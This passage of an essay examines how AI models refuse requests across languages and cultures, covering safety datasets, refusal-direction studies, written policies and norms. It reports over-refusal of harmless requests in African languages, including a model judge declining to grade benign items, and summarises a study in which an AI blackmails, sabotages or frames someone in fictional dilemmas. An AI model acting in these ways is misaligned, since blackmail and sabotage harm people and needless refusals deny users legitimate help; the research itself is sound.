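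Since Grok wrote everything in English first, the collection can't show whether natively written data works better than translated data. To find out, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on translated examples and another on the same number of natively written ones, then test both on requests written by other native speakers. The moderation studies give some reason to expect native writing to help, since Tamil-speaking survivors of harassment recognised codes that gig workers would probably miss. But the survivors were labelling posts, so applying the result to refusals is an inference.

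The requests are also rather clear-cut. All three annotators gave the same label to 98.8% of them, far more agreement than raters reach on slurs. Some annotators had revised their labels after hearing that agreement was low, but the high agreement is probably mainly because Grok was instructed to produce requests that were either benign or "highly dangerous or illegal". Few of them resemble a veiled threat such as the comment about old wooden buildings, so a model that handles them well may still miss one.

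Even so, nearly half of the existing dedicated safety filters had an F1 of 53% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in the African languages. Some mostly missed harm and others mostly flagged harmless requests, as in languages A and B. The best open model, a general-purpose model with extra training in African languages, scored 90.6%, which suggests that knowing the language mattered more than specialising in safety.

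Azime and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade models' replies. For handling risk, GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model tested, scored almost as well in the African languages (96.7 out of 100) as in English (98.8). Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 in the African languages and 76.0 in English. Many weak replies were what the researchers call "incidental non-assistance", in which a model gives no harmful help only because its answer is garbled or incomplete. A simple count of refusals would include some of these failures.

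Refusals also affected grading. When the researchers tried Claude Fable 5 as the judge, it returned no verdict on 12 of 350 harmless requests in English (3%) and 40 of 370 in the African languages (11%). A recent, capable model can therefore still be more cautious in these languages, even when it is only grading a reply.

The researchers then trained small models on their data in two ways. Plain training paired each request with a suitable reply. Structured training also made the model state whether the request was safe and which category it belonged to before replying. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores out of 100 in the African languages.

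| Model | Training | Handling risk | Cultural understanding | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | None | 50.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Plain | 73.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Structured | 38.5 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | None | 50.3 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Plain | 68.7 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Structured | 66.4 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

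Plain training made both models considerably safer and more fluent. But it didn't improve their cultural understanding, and AfriqueQwen's score for it fell by about ten points, which is surprising because the training data was built around African scenarios. Short, standard refusals may show little cultural knowledge for a judge to reward, or the models may have learned what a good refusal sounds like without learning much about the place. Grok wrote both the training and test scenarios, so part of the safety gain may come from the models' familiarity with its style.

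Azime and colleagues' refusal detector, which can be used to count refusals, may be the most immediately useful product. Its F1 was above 90% in both English and the African languages, compared with less than 70% for an existing multilingual detector.

### Whether refusal carries over between languages

Nobody is going to collect 2,000 checked requests in every language, so much depends on whether safety training in one language carries over to others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for an answer inside the models. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and measured the refusal signal in each, much as Oppong and colleagues did for Twi and Hausa. They compared the signals *r*₁ and *r*₂ of two languages with:

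similarity = (*r*₁ · *r*₂) / (|*r*₁| |*r*₂|)

The result is 1 if the signals point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The signals were roughly parallel across languages. When the researchers strengthened the English signal in Gemma 2 9B, the model almost completely stopped complying with harmful prompts in most other languages, but in Yoruba compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

This suggests that a model has one shared mechanism for refusing, but recognises what to refuse better in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly each model separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. This is the situation in languages A and B, where the model has a rule but can't identify which requests it applies to. The score doesn't fully explain compliance,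 though. Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet it complied with 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) used the model Qwen2.5 14B to repeat the work with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia.

| Language | Separation score | Harmful prompts the model complied with | After strengthening the English signal |
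|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | Not reported |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

Transfer therefore seems to vary in degree across languages. Belarusian behaved much like English, while Tajik and Bashkir benefited only partly. The Bashkir signal was almost unrelated to the English one at the stage of processing where the English signal was clearest, although the two were more alike at later stages. This helps reconcile Wang and colleagues' result with that of Oppong and colleagues, who found little of the English signal in small models processing African languages.

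Ivanova tested only one model, checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and notes that a prompt may not be equally harmful after translation. Both studies started from English prompts, so they show how consistently models refuse the same request across languages. They cannot show whether a model that refuses a plain threat will recognise a threat made in local coded language.

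English safety training would probably help more in Belarusian than in Bashkir, but this too is an inference, because neither study trained a model on safety data. Yoon and colleagues did train a small model on such data, and the English examples made it less helpful only in English.

### Written rules

A developer can also write a policy and have the model apply it to each request. Changing a policy takes minutes, and users can read it and object. But a policy based on wording can lead to mistakes. In one of the moderation cases, reviewers fluent in Japanese removed "drop dead" because their rule depended on the words "death to", and a model that followed the same rule would refuse to write the same sentence. Models may do better with a policy based on meaning, but this is only an inference.

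The evidence so far is not encouraging. Patel and colleagues found that giving models more of a written definition of antisemitism didn't reliably help. AfriGuard tested how well models sort requests into ten categories of harm, and no dedicated filter averaged more than 33%. That includes DynaGuard, which applies rules its user writes. But DynaGuard is small, and the task was hard enough that even Claude Opus 5 averaged only 54%.

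AI companies also publish general rules for their own models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. They keep a few absolute limits because clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. Otherwise they prefer judgement, since rules can't anticipate every situation. They want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what a person wants, taking the request "neither too literally nor too liberally". They also say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, which amounts to insisting that *R* is greater than zero.

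Under the constitution, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, which is close to the threshold formula. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the help, but it can assist with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to assume good intentions by default. In an example from the 2024 version, the model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but should describe common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it. If the user is lying, OpenAI considers that misuse by the user, not misbehaviour by the model.

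Both documents therefore call for same-meaning consistency, at least in spirit. But a model can follow them and still write the *madoadoa* leaflet, because an instruction to look for the most plausible meaning doesn't help if the model doesn't know the word. The shoplifting rule has a similar weakness, since it depends on the user revealing a bad intention in words the model recognises.

### Asking what the person meant

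When a request is ambiguous, the model can ask about it. The Model Spec recommends clarifying questions when a wrong guess would cost more than the interruption. Suppose a question costs a tenth as much as a wrongful refusal, every harmless user answers it, and half of the harmful users lie successfully while the others give up. With *R* = 1 and *H* = 4, the expected costs are:

- helping: 4*p*
- refusing: 1 − *p*
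- asking: 0.1 + 2*p*

Asking has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 5% and 30%, which includes the suspicious requests in both language A and language B. If the model asks about those requests, it refuses no harmless people in either language and helps with 65 harmful requests in each. This is a clear improvement in B, where it used to help with all 100. In A, the number of harmful requests it helps with rises from 30 to 65, but it also stops refusing 230 harmless people, and the total loss falls.

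Asking for clarification would still treat speakers of the three languages unequally. The model would question 30% of requests in language A and 40% in language B, but it would never need to question English speakers because it can refuse their suspicious requests with more confidence. People who have to explain an ordinary endearment every few days may reasonably feel distrusted.

The result also depends heavily on how many harmful users lie when asked what they mean. If they all lied successfully, asking would always be worse than helping without asking. Moderation studies can't supply the figure, because moderators hardly ever question the people whose posts they judge. A developer could estimate it by having the model ask users about a random sample of ambiguous requests and having native speakers read the conversations that follow. The wording of the question would need testing too.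 "What's the occasion?" gives a grandmother who wants a verse with *to'oborni* an easy way to explain herself, whereas "Are you thinking of harming yourself?" would probably alarm her.

### Reasons and examples

Developers also have to choose between showing a model many correct decisions and teaching it why they are correct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared the two at Anthropic, mainly on the older model Claude Sonnet 4. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases before the extra training. Afterwards the results were as follows:

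- Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%.
- Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1%, with a tenth as much data.

The quality of the explanations accounted for most of the difference. An AI rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%. Models trained on the advice also did better on a broader set of tests, although the advice looked nothing like the test cases.

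Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn to represent itself as a system that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. By the same logic, a model trained to refuse every request containing "death to" might learn to treat angry people in general as suspect.

None of these experiments compared languages, and blackmail by an AI is very different from misreading a Persian slogan. Researchers also disagree about how far such training carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for another Anthropic team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate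 Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues looked for the same fault in new tests, which is a smaller change than moving from one culture to another. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on near-copies of a test improved the score on that test without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. Given Lindsey's warning, a developer shouldn't assume that good English explanations will produce good decisions in Hausa.

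Teaching a model the reasons for refusing would probably help more with some kinds of coded and indirect speech than with others. Suppose a model has learned that a slogan against a ruler normally expresses opposition, but becomes dangerous when it names someone whom others are trying to kill. It could apply this to the Turkish *kahrolsun*, literally "may it be ruined", which protesters use to mean "down with", even if no training example contained the word. But it couldn't work out from a principle that "spots" can mean people from another ethnic group, and would need examples, a glossary or a native speaker to learn that. Examples can work well for a single custom, as the training on taarof showed, but the researchers tested that model only on taarof.

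A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same decisions in a few languages, but include explanations for only one copy. Native speakers of other languages would then write coded threats and harmless requests that sound alarming. If the copy trained with explanations missed fewer of the threats and refused fewer of the harmless requests, the reasons would have carried over between cultures.

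### Whose norms

A model that understood every request perfectly would still have to decide which ones to refuse. In the threshold formula, knowledge of a language improves *p*, but *R* and *H* depend on values, so two people who agree on what a request means can still disagree about how bad it would be to help.

Some people want universal limits because a call to murder a neighbour is as bad in Nairobi as in Oslo. Common limits also make it harder for a government to demand an exception for its own critics. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights but also on Apple's terms of service, which shows how easily one country's business practices can be included in principles meant to be universal.

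The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has faced a similar objection. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association warned its drafters against a statement of purely Western values. Defenders reply that the drafters included Peng-chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, and that Mehta got "all men are born free and equal" changed to "all human beings". This is a good answer for broad principles such as equality, but it doesn't settle whether a model should write a joke about a prophet.

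Others want models to follow local norms, as TikTok does with some of its rules. People know their own society better than a company in California does, and an AI that gives everybody American answers could gradually weaken other traditions. But as on TikTok, local norms can silence the people they restrict. Suppose a young woman in Riyadh asks for help with a letter telling her parents that she no longer wants to cover her hair. A model that judged harm by the average local view might refuse her, though she needs the help more than most people who share that view.

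Defenders of local norms can answer that universal norms also silence minorities. A student in Paris may want help explaining to her secular parents why she has started to cover her hair, and a model that treated the headscarf only as a sign of oppression would fail her. Both points are fair, but they support helping each woman with a decision about her own life, whatever most people around her think. That principle isn't specific to French or Saudi culture, though someone who thinks families should have authority over such choices would still reject it.

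It is less useful when a request affects other people. One AfriGuard training example asks for a fiery speech in which opposition leaders in Togo accuse the United States of plotting a coup and using NGOs to fund protests. The collection labels it unsafe, and the model reply declines to spread unsubstantiated allegations. The accusation could put charity workers in danger. But politicians everywhere make unproven accusations, and the same family has ruled Togo since 1967. If a model refused to write such speeches for the opposition but helped edit the government's equally doubtful statements, it would help the government.

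Local circumstances can properly change *H* without changing the standard. A leaflet about *madoadoa* is more dangerous shortly before a Kenyan election because people have killed over such words there. A cartoon that might provoke a riot among those it offends is a harder case. Counting the risk of a riot towards *H* lets any group get more refusals by threatening violence, but ignoring it may leave bystanders hurt. One reasonable compromise is to count only violence that a text encourages and to warn the user about violence it might provoke, though people living near a likely riot may not accept this.

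The earlier distinction between decoding a post and judging it is also useful for refusals. A model can use local knowledge to work out what a request means, then apply a short list of shared limits on serious harm. A school or religious organisation that wants stricter rules for its own chatbot could add them openly. The model shouldn't guess a person's values from their language or location, because that would impose the majority's norms on people who reject them.

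This extends an argument about moderation to refusals, and nobody has shown that it works there. Private conversations make the extension somewhat easier to defend, because many local norms concern what people may display in public, and a draft letter that only its author can see is not public. The argument is weaker when the user plans to publish the text, and it doesn't settle what a company should do when national law forbids the answer.
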